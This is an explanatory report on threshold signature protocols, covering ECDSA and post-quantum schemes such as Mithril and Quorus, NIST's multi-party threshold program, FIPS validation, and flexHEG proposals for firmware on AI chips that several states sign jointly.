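One method uses an encryption scheme that allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. To compute 4 × 5, party 1 encrypts its 4 and sends it to party 3. Without decrypting it, party 3 multiplies it by 5 and adds a random number, 6. Party 1 decrypts the result and gets 26, which is 4 modulo 11. Party 3 keeps −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The two results add up to 9, which is 20 modulo 11, and neither party has learned the other's secret. A corrupt party could encrypt something other than what the protocol requires, so the parties also have to prove that they followed it.

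The multi-party scheme in *Distributed ECDSA Signatures* (Adjedj, Ashur and colleagues, 2026) uses Paillier encryption, which dates from 1999. Paillier arithmetic is modulo a very large number unrelated to the signature's modulus, so the parties need extra proofs that their inputs are in the right range. *TECLA* (Bouvier, Castagnos and colleagues, 2026) uses class groups, a different kind of mathematical structure in which encrypted arithmetic can use the signature's own modulus. The paper's main argument for class groups is that the parties have to send less data.

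TECLA works only for two parties, one of whom may be corrupt, so it would suit a pair of states that each want a veto. The team's other proposal, THE CLASH, allows any quorum, and its proof covers static attackers.

DKLs uses oblivious transfer. In this technique, a sender offers two values and the receiver gets one of them. The sender does not learn which one the receiver took, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Suppose party 1 again has 4 and party 3 has 5, which is 101 in binary. Party 1 picks the random numbers 1, 2 and 3, one for each binary digit, and makes three offers:

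| Digit of party 3's number | Value if the digit is 0 | Value if the digit is 1 | Party 3 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones: 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Twos: 0 | 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 |
| Fours: 1 | 3 | 3 + 16 = 19, leaving 8 | 8 |

Party 3's values add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Party 1 keeps −(1 + 2 + 3), which is 5 modulo 11. The two numbers again add up to 9. Real keys have about 256 binary digits, so this approach generally sends more data than encryption does, but it needs little computation. DKLs also uses a related technique that handles many products at once.

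### Fewer rounds and prepared signatures

The first practical ECDSA protocols for any quorum needed eight rounds, and later ones needed four and then three. In 2025, two groups each claimed the first two-round protocol. Dahari-Garbian, Nof and Parker (2025) presented Trout, and Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) presented the protocol behind Twig in *Threshold ECDSA in Two Rounds*. Both protocols use class groups. The Twig team reports messages of 1.2 to 1.9 kibibytes at 128-bit security.

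Trout can identify the party that made a run fail. Its successor, Trout++, adds a first round that does not depend on the key, the message or the choice of signers. Nof and Parker (2026) explain in *Trout++* that this lets them combine the scheme with ROAST, the wrapper protocol mentioned earlier for FROST. With ROAST, the coordinator starts a new run as soon as enough parties have responded, instead of waiting for an unresponsive party. For a committee that has to release a security fix, avoiding that wait is more useful than saving a round.

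Preparing the first round in advance is also risky. According to Lyu and colleagues, earlier ECDSA schemes lose some security with every prepared signature that the parties have released but not yet used. They claim to have solved this problem for schemes that allow any quorum. A committee that signs rarely can avoid it by preparing nothing in advance.

KU, from a team at the custody-technology firm Dfns, instead assumes that most of the parties are honest. This makes multiplication much easier, because each party can multiply its own shares of two secrets to get a share of the product, on a polynomial of twice the degree. In July, Antoine Urban of Dfns complained that standardization efforts had "heavily favored the dishonest-majority setting". His abstract gives an average time of 1.3 milliseconds for each prepared signature when the parties make them in large batches, but does not mention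 the hardware or the number of parties. KU could suit a 4-of-7 committee, but not the 5-of-7 committee meant to withstand four corrupt states.

### A dozen candidates for ECDSA

At the January workshop, Nikolaos Makriyannis of Fireblocks argued that multi-party ECDSA was mature enough for the community to make a single joint submission covering Paillier-based protocols and the alternatives. Teams then sent in six more writeups that cover ECDSA, three in July and three in the last round. They can still merge their proposals before they submit packages.

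There has been little public debate about the choice on the project's forum so far. NIST encouraged every team to start a thread there and invite feedback. Quentin Combal started one for the TECLA team on 2 February (Combal 2026, *TECLA and THE CLASH previews*), which has 52 views and no replies.

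## 2026: the proposals for post-quantum signatures

NIST plans to disallow elliptic-curve signatures by 2035. Six of the writeups in category N1 cover only post-quantum signatures. Mithril, Quorus and TALUS split an ML-DSA key. Haystack and TALH are for hash-based signatures, and ATMACA is for FALCON, another lattice-based scheme.

### Why an ML-DSA signer discards signatures

Like a Schnorr signer, an ML-DSA signer computes z = nonce + challenge × key. But in ML-DSA the key, the nonce and z are long lists of small numbers, and the verifier rejects any z containing a number above a limit. Without that limit, a forger would only have to solve ordinary linear equations.

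An ML-DSA nonce has to stay small, which makes it harder to hide the key. In the toy Schnorr scheme, the nonce could be any number modulo 11, so adding it to a secret gave a result that revealed nothing. Suppose one number in an ML-DSA nonce is between −10 and 10, and the signer adds a secret amount (challenge × key) between −2 and 2 to get z. If z is 12, the nonce was 10 and the secret amount was 2. If z is 11, the secret amount was 1 or 2. But if z is between −8 and 8, all five secret amounts are equally likely. The signer therefore publishes z only if it falls in that range, which happens 17 times out of 21, and otherwise starts again with a new nonce.

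In ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, z contains 1,024 numbers, and all of them must pass. The nonce ranges over about 131,000 in each direction, and the secret amount is at most 78, so each number passes 99.94% of the time. All 1,024 pass only about 54% of the time.

A second test concerns rounding. The signer hashes a rounded commitment, but the verifier can compute the commitment only with a small error that depends on a second part of the key. If the commitment is 44 and the error is 2, the signer rounds to 40 and the verifier rounds 46 to 50, so their challenges differ. The signer therefore discards candidates too close to a rounding boundary, which also keeps the error from revealing the second part of the key. About 43% of candidates pass this test and 23.5% pass both, so signing takes 4.25 attempts on average. For ML-DSA-65, the next version up, *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA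 via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) gives pass rates of 62% for the first test and 32% for the rounding test, so about one candidate in five passes both.

### Why testing is harder for a group

If several parties publish their parts of z and the total then fails the test, the failed total is already public and may reveal something about the key. The parties therefore have to test the total before they reveal it.

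Each party could instead test its own part in private, but all of them would have to pass in the same attempt. If three parties each faced an independent test as strict as the one for ML-DSA-44, they would need 4.25 × 4.25 × 4.25, or about 77, joint attempts on average. Five parties would need almost 1,400. These figures are only illustrative, since the real odds depend on how the parties choose their nonces. They still show why a protocol that works easily for Schnorr signatures does not carry over to ML-DSA.

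### Mithril: short shares and private tests

In *Mithril*, Celi, Delerue and colleagues (2026) plan to use private tests and improve the odds. Their writeup draws on *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, a conference paper by Celi, del Pino and colleagues that contains the proofs and most of the measurements.

Shamir's shares are unsuitable here because they are too large. In the toy Schnorr example, party 1 multiplied its share by a coefficient (7 × 10) before using it. With ML-DSA's much larger modulus, products like this would make z far too long for the verifier to accept.

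Mithril divides the key into small numbers that add up to it. In a 2-of-3 scheme, a key of 2 might be the sum of 1, −1 and 2. Parties 1 and 2 know the first number, parties 1 and 3 know the second, and parties 2 and 3 know the third. Each party lacks one number, but any two parties together know all three. If parties 1 and 3 sign, party 1 can use 1 and −1 while party 3 uses 2.

In a 5-of-7 scheme, each group of three states has its own secret. That makes 35 secrets, and each state holds 15 of them. Four corrupt states still lack the secret that only the other three know, so they cannot compute the key.

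Each signing attempt has three rounds:

1. Each party picks a nonce and publishes a hash of its commitment.
2. The parties reveal their commitments and add them up.
3. Each party computes the challenge and its part of z, tests that part in private, and publishes it only if it passes.

If every part passes its private test, the parties add the parts together and check that the total meets ML-DSA's limits. The private tests protect the key, and the final check only makes sure that the standard verifier will accept the signature. The parties add noise to their commitments, so revealing the commitments is safe even if a test fails later.

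To make the odds acceptable, the parties choose their nonces from a high-dimensional ball instead of a cube, which makes it more likely that they all pass together. They also run several copies of the protocol in parallel, so each three-round attempt succeeds at least half the time. A signature therefore takes about six rounds on average.

The cost depends heavily on the size of the group. With six parties and ML-DSA-44, Celi and colleagues give these amounts of data for each party in one attempt:

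| Quorum | Data per party |
|---|---|
| 2-of-6 | 21 kB |
| 3-of-6 | 100 kB |
| 4-of-6 | 388 kB |
| 5-of-6 | 525 kB |
| 6-of-6 | 194 kB |

The last row is lower because each party then holds only one secret. With seven parties, the worst quorum needs about 6 MB per attempt, and with eight it needs about 70 MB. The paper's rough formula for how the amount of data grows makes 5-of-7 the worst case for seven parties, so a signature might take 12 MB per state. A committee that signs a few times a month could handle that, but it could not expand to a dozen members and keep the amount of data similar.

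The team has tested groups of up to six parties and plans to test groups of eight. A 4-of-6 signing attempt with computers in Taipei, Virginia and London took 751 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for messages. The computation took about 12 milliseconds per party on a laptop.

### What Mithril's proof covers

Mithril's security and planned key generation suit the committee well. The scheme is secure against a static attacker who controls one party fewer than the quorum, or four states in a 5-of-7 committee. The proof relies on the unforgeability of ordinary ML-DSA and on a lattice problem that ML-DSA already depends on. The team also plans a key generation protocol without a dealer.

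However, the proof uses the weakest definition of forgery, under which a single honest approval might be enough. Mithril may well meet a stricter definition, but a committee that wants to know that five states approved each update would need a proof that it does.

Mithril also cannot identify a party that makes signing fail. Up to half of all attempts fail by chance, so a corrupt state can claim that its private test failed, and nobody can check. Only a long run of failures would be suspicious. If half of attempts normally succeed, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 1,000. A committee of seven could still get a signature by trying all 21 groups of five. Ten attempts with each group would take a few minutes at one second per attempt, if the corrupt states do not also delay their messages. The states' computers would need permission to retry automatically once officials had approved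 the update.

The parties can also divide an existing ML-DSA key without changing the public key. Celi and colleagues estimate that this reduces security by 7 to 12 bits. Dividing a manufacturer's key would let states take over signing for chips that already accept that key, but the states could not verify that the manufacturer had deleted its copy of the undivided key.

Silence Laboratories, a competitor, argues in a post on its own protocol, *Pebble*, that Mithril achieves its efficiency by relying on "a few assumptions and heuristics". The company objects to the proof but does not present an attack on the scheme. Celi and colleagues themselves describe one bound in their parameters as heuristic and say that if it is wrong, the parties could safely make somewhat fewer signatures. They chose the parameters for about 2^50 signing requests, far more than a firmware committee would ever make.

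Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues (2026) published the paper on the rival protocol, Pebble, on 28 July. Pebble replaces the ball with a bell-shaped distribution, which is an older approach, and the company claims comparable efficiency. It is not among the 60 previews, so it could enter the process only if a team that has presented a preview adopted it.

Mithril's publication history could also cause confusion. Borin, Celi and colleagues (2025) withdrew an earlier preprint in May 2026, but only because they had split it into two papers, one on ML-DSA and one on a different lattice signature.

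### Quorus: testing a candidate that nobody can see

In *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), the parties keep the whole candidate in shares, test it jointly, and reveal z only if it passes. Four of the five team members work at J.P. Morgan.

Shamir's shares make it easy to add and multiply hidden numbers, but comparing a hidden number with a limit requires its binary digits. The parties therefore prepare a random mask in advance and hold shares of both the whole mask and each of its binary digits. If the hidden number is 5 and the mask is 6, they publish the sum, 11, which reveals nothing because the mask is random. They then subtract the hidden digits of 6 from the digits of 11, as in written subtraction. This gives them shares of the digits of 5, which they can compare with the limit.

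Each of these steps requires the parties to exchange messages, and computing the hash function the same way would require far more. Quorus avoids this by adding noise to the commitment, as Mithril does. The parties can then publish the rounded commitment, even if the candidate later fails, and hash it in the ordinary way. The signing algorithm differs from the ML-DSA standard's, but the standard verifier accepts the signatures.

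Quorus is designed for up to 64 signers and has a stronger type of security proof than Mithril. Bienstock and colleagues show that the protocol stays secure when it runs as part of a larger system by comparing it with a perfectly trustworthy helper. It provides security with abort, and the team plans to discuss adaptive attackers and how to identify culprits in the full specification.

A 5-of-7 committee that wants protection against four corrupt states cannot get it from Quorus, which requires that fewer than half of the signers be corrupt. With five signers, at most two can be. The limit also applies to the key itself. If the states share it so that two of them learn nothing, any three can combine their shares and recover it. Making all seven states sign would raise the limit to three, but then any state could block an update.

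The measurements are less complete than Mithril's. Celi and colleagues compare their scheme with an earlier version of Quorus. For five parties, they report an average of 79 rounds and 0.7 MB per party for each signature, or 23 rounds and 1.5 MB if the parties run eight attempts in parallel. Preparation takes another 136 or 37 rounds, respectively, and these figures exclude the work of generating the masks and similar random values. At 0.2 seconds per message, the parallel version would take about 12 seconds in total, which firmware signers could easily accept.

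Those figures may soon be out of date. Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues (2025) revised their preprint on 28 January 2026 and updated the benchmarks to match changes in the protocol. In the writeup, they say they expect further substantial changes and have not yet tested Quorus on a real network. The code that Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues (2026) describe in a *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* covers only the signing phase, not the preparation.

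| | Mithril | Quorus |
|---|---|---|
| Size of group | Up to 8 parties; 6 tested | Up to 64 signers |
| Corrupt states allowed in a 5-of-7 committee | 4 | 2 |
| Average rounds per signature | 6 | 23, plus 37 in advance |
| Data per party and signature | About 1 MB for 5-of-6; perhaps 12 MB for 5-of-7 | More than 3.4 MB for 5 signers |
| Speed | 751 ms for a 4-of-6 attempt across three continents | 19 ms of computation for 5 signers, in the 79-round version |
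| Attacker in the proof | Static | Active; adaptive case to follow |
| Key generation without a dealer | Yes | Yes |
| Patents flagged | Yes | No |

Mithril's patent flag refers to two pending patents that belong to PQShield, a company that employs five of the six team members.

### TALUS and two other approaches

In *TALUS*, Kao (2026) attributes the large number of rounds in earlier schemes to the rounding test. The test depends on the second part of the key, so parties that hold this part in shares must run the test jointly at every attempt. Kao's remedy, "boundary clearance", is to use only nonces whose commitments are far enough from a rounding boundary that the hidden error cannot change the result. The parties then do not have to test the error at signing. For example, if values are rounded to the nearest ten and the error is at most 2, a commitment of 44 could round to 40 or 50, but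 a commitment of 41 always rounds to 40.

TALUS has a team of two. NIST lists it for both key generation and signing, with a patent flag. The team revised its writeup on 11 August, a month after its preview talk. For the 5-of-7 committee, the package will have to include a proof of security with four corrupt signers and no trusted dealer. Fewer rounds would be a minor advantage, because the committee can wait.

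Changing how the nonce is made has side effects in all these schemes. When parties add up their nonces, the total is more often near the middle of the range than at the edges, because large positive and negative values tend to cancel. In *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, this raises the measured success rate for ML-DSA-65 to between 21% and 45% per attempt, depending on the group. Verification is unaffected, but the signatures no longer follow the same distribution as ordinary ML-DSA signatures, so a security proof for ordinary ML-DSA does not automatically cover them.

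The SplitForge team plans a two-party ML-DSA scheme in a submission that also covers RSA and ECDSA. A third party has to prepare random values for the two signers in advance. According to Celi and colleagues, each signature requires 234 MB of these values and an average of 60 signing rounds. Seven states could not use the scheme because it allows only two signers, and even two states would need to agree on whom to trust with the preparation.

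In another approach, the parties encrypt the ML-DSA key with fully homomorphic encryption, compute the signature on encrypted data, and jointly decrypt only the result. At the January workshop, Damien Stehlé of CryptoLab reported that his group's methods could make a threshold signature in two rounds and less than a second with Dilithium, the design on which ML-DSA is based. The abstract on NIST's workshop page does not give the number of parties.

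### Haystack and TALH: dividing a hash-based key

Hash-based signatures rely on fewer security assumptions than ML-DSA, and US rules accept some of them for firmware in national security systems. However, signing with them is harder to divide among several parties. Brandão and Peralta do not expect an efficient threshold version that works for any quorum and needs little storage.

In the simplest hash-based scheme, the private key is a list of secret numbers and the public key is a list of their hashes. The message's digest determines which secrets the signer reveals, and the verifier hashes them and compares the results with the public key. Each list is good for only one signature. Several parties can divide a Schnorr key among themselves because they can combine their public values into the joint public key. They can't do this with hashes, because the hash of a sum can't be computed from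 the hashes of its shares.

Haystack, John Kelsey's scheme for stateful signatures such as LMS, works around this with a trusted dealer and a very large file. In a simplified version with two signers, suppose one secret in the private key is 7. Using keys from the dealer, the signers derive the random-looking numbers 4 and 9, which add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11. The dealer writes a correction of 5 in the file, because 2 + 5 = 7. A coordinator who has the file can find the secret only if both signers release their numbers. The signers store very little, but the file must contain corrections for every one-time key.

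According to Kelsey's abstract, the file is 0.1 to 10 gibibytes for typical LMS keys. Only the coordinator needs it, and the signers can use devices as small as smartcards. The coordinator does not have to be trusted, and each participant does about as much computation as for an ordinary LMS signature. A chip verifies the result like any other LMS signature.

Haystack also makes it less likely that the signers will accidentally use a one-time key twice. With a single signer, restoring one device from an old backup can cause this. In a 5-of-7 committee, at least three devices would have to lose their record of the first signature. Three corrupt member states could still deliberately hide that signature, unless each one-time key belongs to a fixed group of signers.

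The dealer is a more serious problem for rival governments. They would need a way to create the key and the file jointly, which would take a great deal of joint hashing. Haystack would better suit a single government or company that wants to protect a key from theft by spreading it over several devices.

TALH is a one-person proposal from the last preview round. NIST lists it in both signing categories, N1 and S1, so it covers signatures for a standard verifier as well as a design that NIST has not specified. It has no patent flag.

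A result Naman Kumar presented at the January workshop, "Black-Box Threshold Signing of Hash-Based Signatures is Impossible", may limit what such schemes can achieve. A black-box method uses the hash function only by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. The alternative is to compute the function jointly, gate by gate. The MiniMPC team plans tools for doing this with NIST's hash functions, even if all parties but one are corrupt. A committee could in principle build a signing protocol from these tools, but a single SLH-DSA signature takes a very large number of hash computations.

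### FALCON and HAWK

FALCON signatures are shorter than ML-DSA's, about 0.7 kB instead of 2.4 kB, which would help chips with little memory. To sign, the holder of the private key uses carefully controlled randomness to choose a lattice point close to the message's digest. This choice takes many steps that depend on one another and on the key, so it is hard to divide among several signers.

ATMACA, from a team of four, is the only proposal for a threshold version of FALCON. NIST has put it in category N1, although the January call mentioned FN-DSA, the planned NIST version of FALCON, only as a possible later addition. Kettle, from a team of eight, proposes a threshold version of HAWK, a related scheme with simpler arithmetic. Kettle is in Class S because NIST has not specified HAWK. Both teams presented their plans in the last round and revised their writeups in September. Neither proposal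 has a patent flag.

### Lattice signatures that need a new verifier

The difficulties with ML-DSA arise because its designers did not intend it for groups. Teams in Class S can choose a signature that is easier to divide among signers. NIST describes seven of the 17 signing writeups in that class as lattice-based, and two of them, Hermine and Tanuki, build on a signature called Raccoon.

Raccoon has no rejection test. It uses a much larger nonce instead, so the edges of the range hardly matter. If the toy nonce is between −10,000 and 10,000 and the secret amount is still at most 2, z falls outside the safe range about once in 5,000 signatures, instead of 4 times in 21. Real parameters make the leak small enough to ignore for a limited number of signatures. The price is a longer z. Celi and colleagues compare their scheme with two earlier threshold schemes of this type:

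| Scheme | Largest group | Average rounds | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | 6 | 6 | 1.3 kB | 2.4 kB |
| Threshold Raccoon | 1,024 | 3 | 3.8 kB | 12.4 kB |
| Ringtail | 1,024 | 2 | 4.5 kB | 13.4 kB |

Tanuki combines Ringtail with another two-round scheme. It allows up to 1,024 signers, most of whom may be corrupt, and the signers can do part of the work before they have a message to sign. It has a patent flag.

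Hermine is closer to what a committee of states needs. It also takes two rounds, and according to its abstract, it offers key generation without a dealer, an efficient way to refresh the shares, and a way to identify the culprit without extra messages when signing fails. The call requires none of these three features, and Mithril does not offer the last. Hermine has no patent flag.

But an ML-DSA verifier would reject signatures from either scheme, because they have a different format and the numbers in z are larger than ML-DSA allows. A chip would need Raccoon's verification rules and room for a signature about five times as long. A chip's first verifier is usually permanent, so states could not add Raccoon to that stage on chips they had already bought.

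A chip could start with a permanent ML-DSA verifier and use it to load a second verifier for Raccoon. The holder of the ML-DSA key could then replace the second verifier with one that accepts anything. The states would have to divide that key as well, so they would still need a threshold scheme for ML-DSA.

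## After the previews: the steps from a package to an approved product

None of the 60 previews has become a full submission. On 20 November 2026, NIST's submissions page listed no packages and no deadline for them. NIST had said it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round of preview talks, which ended on 13 October. A committee of states that wanted an approved product would have to wait for several more steps, and NIST has planned only some of them.

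### The wait for packages

The January call set 19 October as the deadline for complete packages, only six days after the last preview talk. The schedule had already slipped once before the call came out. Regenscheid (2025) told the forum in *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups* that a lapse in US government funding had delayed the workshop and the first preview deadline.

Teams also need a template from NIST, which the call requires them to follow in their package documents. NIST expected to release the template in October but still listed it as forthcoming on 20 November.

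The original timetable gave teams 17 weeks between the last preview deadline and the package deadline. The last previews were actually due on 7 August, and 17 weeks after that is 4 December 2026. NIST is unlikely to give teams only two weeks' notice for documents that have no template yet, so the packages will probably arrive in 2027.

### Planned steps and possible ones

| Step | What happens | Status on 20 November 2026 |
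|---|---|---|
| Packages | Teams submit specifications, code, measurements and patent notes | Planned, without a date |
| Posting | NIST posts the packages it accepts, about 30 days after the deadline | Planned |
| Public analysis | Teams present their schemes and outside experts look for flaws | Planned |
| Report | NIST describes the schemes and considers what to do next | Expected about 2027 |
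| Narrower process | NIST examines schemes for a more specific purpose | Possible |
| Guideline or standard | NIST recommends or specifies a scheme | Possible |
| Validation | Laboratories test products | The program exists, but NIST has no threshold standard to test against |

For the public analysis, Brandão and Peralta plan a series of seminars to present the schemes thoroughly. The 60 writeups come from 53 teams, so if each team submitted one package and NIST held one seminar a week, the series would last about a year. Some teams will probably merge or drop out, which would shorten the series, but a 2027 report still seems optimistic if the packages also arrive that year.

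If a narrower process follows, it could begin with a call for more submissions within a restricted scope, a possibility that Brandão and Peralta mention. For the firmware committee, a useful call would cover only threshold ML-DSA with key generation, for small groups in which most members may be corrupt, but NIST has not proposed one.

NIST would first have to settle some basic questions. In the preface to the call, Brandão and Peralta ask whether to focus on building blocks or whole protocols, which security properties to require, and what to standardize or recommend and when. The first question matters a good deal to states because, if NIST approved only building blocks, such as a method for sharing secrets, each committee would still have to combine them into a signing protocol and find someone to check the result.

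On its project page, NIST says only that it "will consider devising recommendations and guidelines" for interchangeable threshold schemes.

### An attack on TALUS

Public scrutiny of the previews has already revealed that an earlier version of TALUS, the threshold ML-DSA scheme that filters its nonces in advance, was open to an attack that recovers the private key. NIST notes on its page for the July talks that the team edited its slides on 11 September to update the technique that addresses the attack.

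Finding the flaw at this stage is much better than finding it after chips depend on the scheme, but the updated technique also needs review.

The July abstract gives another reason to doubt that TALUS suits the 5-of-7 committee. One version holds the combined nonce in a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, so the states would have to agree on whose processor to trust. The other version is fully distributed but assumes that most of the parties are honest, an assumption the committee does not want to rely on.

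### How long a standard might take

The closest comparison with known dates is NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures. NIST issued the call for these in September 2022 and had received 50 packages by June 2023. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, nine candidates entered the third round after 18 months of evaluation, and NIST expects that round to last about two years. NIST plans a conference for mid-2027, nearly five years after the call, and will probably still be evaluating the candidates then.

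The threshold program has moved more slowly so far. Seven and a half years passed between the draft of its first report in July 2018 and the final call. The signature teams delivered their packages about nine months after their call, while the threshold teams still had no deadline ten months after theirs.

If NIST finished its threshold report at the end of 2027 and immediately opened a narrower process that moved at the pace of the signature search, it would still be evaluating candidates in the autumn of 2032. A standard for joint EdDSA signing would then arrive shortly before 2035, when NIST plans to disallow EdDSA. The committee would therefore get more lasting value from a standard for threshold ML-DSA, even if the EdDSA schemes are easier to build today.

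A threshold standard could come sooner than this. Brandão and Peralta point out that a call for new basic operations requires extensive cryptanalysis, because the operations may rest on new assumptions that nobody has tried hard to break. They expect experts to assess threshold schemes mainly through security proofs, for which much theory already exists. NIST might also write a guideline for a well-studied protocol without holding another call.

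It could also take longer, or never happen. In the signature search, NIST compares schemes that do the same job and intends to standardize some of them, but it does neither in the Threshold Call.

The form of the result may also differ. NIST's first post-quantum process produced Federal Information Processing Standards, while its process for lightweight cryptography, which is meant for devices with few resources, produced a Special Publication.

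The signature search also directly affects some of the threshold previews. HAWK, UOV and MAYO are among the nine candidates. Kettle would divide HAWK keys, DUOV would divide UOV keys, and Vinaigrette would divide both UOV and MAYO keys. If NIST standardizes one of these schemes, chips could check jointly made signatures of that type with a NIST-approved verifier.

### What validation covers

The last step is validation by an independent laboratory. The latest version of the validation standard is FIPS 140-3, but the best-documented multi-party example dates from its predecessor, FIPS 140-2.

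NIST (2018) explained on a certificate that FIPS 140-2 has four increasing levels of security and covers eleven areas of a product's design and implementation. NIST publishes an official list of validated products, which it calls modules, with their versions and any conditions on their use. The certificate covers the module "as tested", so a laboratory's approval of one version does not automatically extend to the next.

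Each module's boundary separates the hardware and software under evaluation from everything around it. For a single signing device, the boundary can be the device's casing. The private key stays inside, the firmware digest goes in, and the signature comes out. The laboratory can check what crosses the boundary and who is allowed to use the module.

When several parties sign together, someone has to decide whether they form one module or several. If they form one, their messages to each other stay inside its boundary. If each party has its own module, its partial signatures are outputs, and the laboratory has to know whether releasing them is safe.

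### The Unbound certificates

One vendor got a multi-party product validated without a threshold standard. Help Net Security's *Unbound Tech’s virtual HSM and key management solution receives FIPS 140-2 certification* reported in 2019 that the Israeli company Unbound Tech had received certificates at Levels 1 and 2. It described Unbound as the "first and only" vendor with a validated module that spanned several machines and relied on multi-party computation instead of physical protection.

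NIST's public list confirms the Level 1 certificate. *Certificate #3378* dates the first validation to 19 February 2019 and lists an update in April 2020. The laboratory UL Verification Services did the testing.

The product has three components, called Entry, Pair and Auxiliary. According to its security policy (Unbound Tech, 2020), all three run the same code, take part in the cryptographic operations and communicate over secure channels. The module's boundary covers every computer they are installed on. The module can sign with RSA and ECDSA and refresh the key shares.

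The security policy calls for testing and certification of five arrangements:

| Where the three components run | Can an attacker with full control of one machine reach all three shares? |
|---|---|
| On three separate machines | No |
| In three virtual machines on one computer | Yes |
| In three containers on one computer | Yes |
| In three processes on one computer | Yes |
| In a single process | Yes |

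The middle arrangements still offer some protection, for example against an attacker who breaks into only one of the virtual machines. But states that distrust one another need separate machines, and the module could conform to the standard without using them.

The list of tested platforms is also narrow. NIST lists eight configurations for the Level 1 certificate, which combine two operating systems (Red Hat Linux and Windows Server), physical or virtual machines, and processors with or without cryptographic acceleration. All eight use the same model of motherboard. NIST's *Unbound Tech EKM Cryptographic Module*, apparently the entry for the Level 2 certificate, lists only two configurations, both with Windows Server.

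Much of the testing concerned ordinary cryptography. The module has algorithm certificates for standard operations such as RSA signing and ECDSA key generation. For ECDSA signing, the tested component signs a digest that the caller has computed. At startup, the module signs test data and compares the results with known answers. In normal use the three components share the work, but Unbound Tech says that for these self-tests one module can carry out every step of an algorithm alone. Passing a self-test therefore gives little assurance that the components work safely together.

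Unbound's main security claim is that one share reveals nothing about the key. The policy lists this protection under "Mitigation of Other Attacks", where the company describes it as going beyond what FIPS 140-2 requires. The standard also let the module export a whole key if someone had marked it as exportable when creating it. Unbound says that most keys are not exportable and that the module does not output secret keys in plaintext. But anyone who could decrypt an exported key would have the whole key, which is what the firmware committee wants to prevent.

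The certificates are no longer current. According to sec-certs' *Unbound Tech EKM Cryptographic Module*, a record of changes to the Level 1 certificate, that certificate's status changed to "Historical" on 2 July 2022 because of a transition to a newer version of NIST's guidance on key agreement. That transition is unrelated to dividing signing keys.

So a vendor could get a multi-party product validated under FIPS 140-2 before NIST had any threshold standard, and may still be able to. This helps a company that has to sell to federal agencies. It would help seven governments much less, because they would still need someone to examine the protocol that keeps their key shares apart.

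### Seven owners and one boundary

Unbound's customers could buy all three components from one vendor and put them under one administrator. The module's security policy gives the "Crypto Officer" full control over configuration and keys, and the module supports only one operator at a time. In the firmware committee, each state would want full control of its own machine and no control over the other states' machines.

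Either way of drawing the boundary causes difficulties:

| | One module for the whole committee | One module per state |
|---|---|---|
| Partial signatures | Stay inside the boundary | Leave the boundary |
| Access for the laboratory | All seven states' systems, or copies of them | One state's system at a time |
| One state changes its software | The committee's whole module changes | Only that state's module changes |
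| What the laboratory needs | A way to test the complete protocol | A precise specification of one party's role |

It is unclear from Unbound's documents whether its three components count as one module or three. The company describes them as forming one logical module, but NIST's certificate is conditional on the module running with "two additional" Unbound modules, which implies that each component is a separate module. The difference may not matter much when one company makes all three, but it would matter to seven governments that each wanted to choose its own supplier.

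Certifying the whole committee as a single module would also make it harder to follow the advice to vary the parties' software and hardware. If each of the seven states could choose between two implementations, a laboratory could not easily test all 2^7 = 128 possible combinations.

Separate modules look more practical for governments, but the lack of a threshold standard is a bigger problem for them. In the failed shortcut for deterministic EdDSA, for example, party 1 gave two correct answers that together revealed its share of the key. A laboratory that tested party 1's machine by checking each answer separately would have found nothing wrong. It would need a specification of which values a party may release, when it must refuse, and what it must delete.

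Signatures from a threshold EdDSA scheme with random nonces pass standard verification, but the scheme does not follow the standard signing algorithm, so it would fail a test that compared its signature with the expected one.

Unbound could avoid this difficulty, because joint RSA signatures are identical to ordinary ones and ECDSA allows random nonces. But Mithril and Quorus both depart from the standard way of making an ML-DSA signature. Unless NIST approved those changes, a laboratory might not be able to treat either as an implementation of ML-DSA signing.

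A validated product may contain algorithms that NIST has not approved. Unbound's policy lists such algorithms, and the module counts as running in its approved mode only when it performs approved services. A vendor could therefore add a threshold protocol to a validated device, but buyers would be wrong to assume that the certificate covered the protocol.

### Approval outside NIST's remit

Part of this system has an international counterpart. Yubico has a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation for a single hardware device that stores keys, and describes the validation as aligned with the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. In principle, states could agree on that standard as the basis for testing each member's device and choose laboratories they all accept. They would still have to agree on a signing protocol. For Schnorr signatures, they could start from the Internet Research Task Force's FROST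 specification, which does not depend on NIST's approval.

NIST's approval also doesn't cover every US government system. Brandão and Peralta note at the front of the call that the part of NIST that runs the threshold project develops standards and guidelines for information in federal systems "other than national security-related information". If the committee's chips went into US national security systems, a NIST guideline on threshold signing would not be enough by itself.

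## 2024 to 2026: proposals for jointly signed firmware on AI chips

The most detailed plan for having several states approve AI-chip firmware is flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple developed it in a series of texts from 2024 and 2025. They call for signatures from several parties, but their passages on approving updates do not name a threshold scheme or mention NIST's threshold program.

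### Rules in the firmware

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips that specialize in the arithmetic these models need. The flexHEG design puts each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller processor that can read and block the data going in and out. This processor's firmware contains the rules it enforces, such as a limit on how much computation one training run may use. If one state could sign the firmware by itself, it could lift the limits on its own chips or cripple its rivals' chips.

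To prevent this, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each update carry signatures from a quorum of authorized parties. An update could change the list of parties and the quorum for the next update. A chip would stop working unless its owner installed updates regularly, for example every three months. The paper leaves open which signature algorithms to use, what to do if someone steals or deletes a private key, and what follows from letting updates change who can sign. The answers depend partly on whether the parties split one key among themselves or each hold their own.

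A shorter memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggests "multisignature contracts". The term comes from cryptocurrency, where such a contract releases funds only after several key holders have signed. None of the memo's seven references is to NIST's threshold program.

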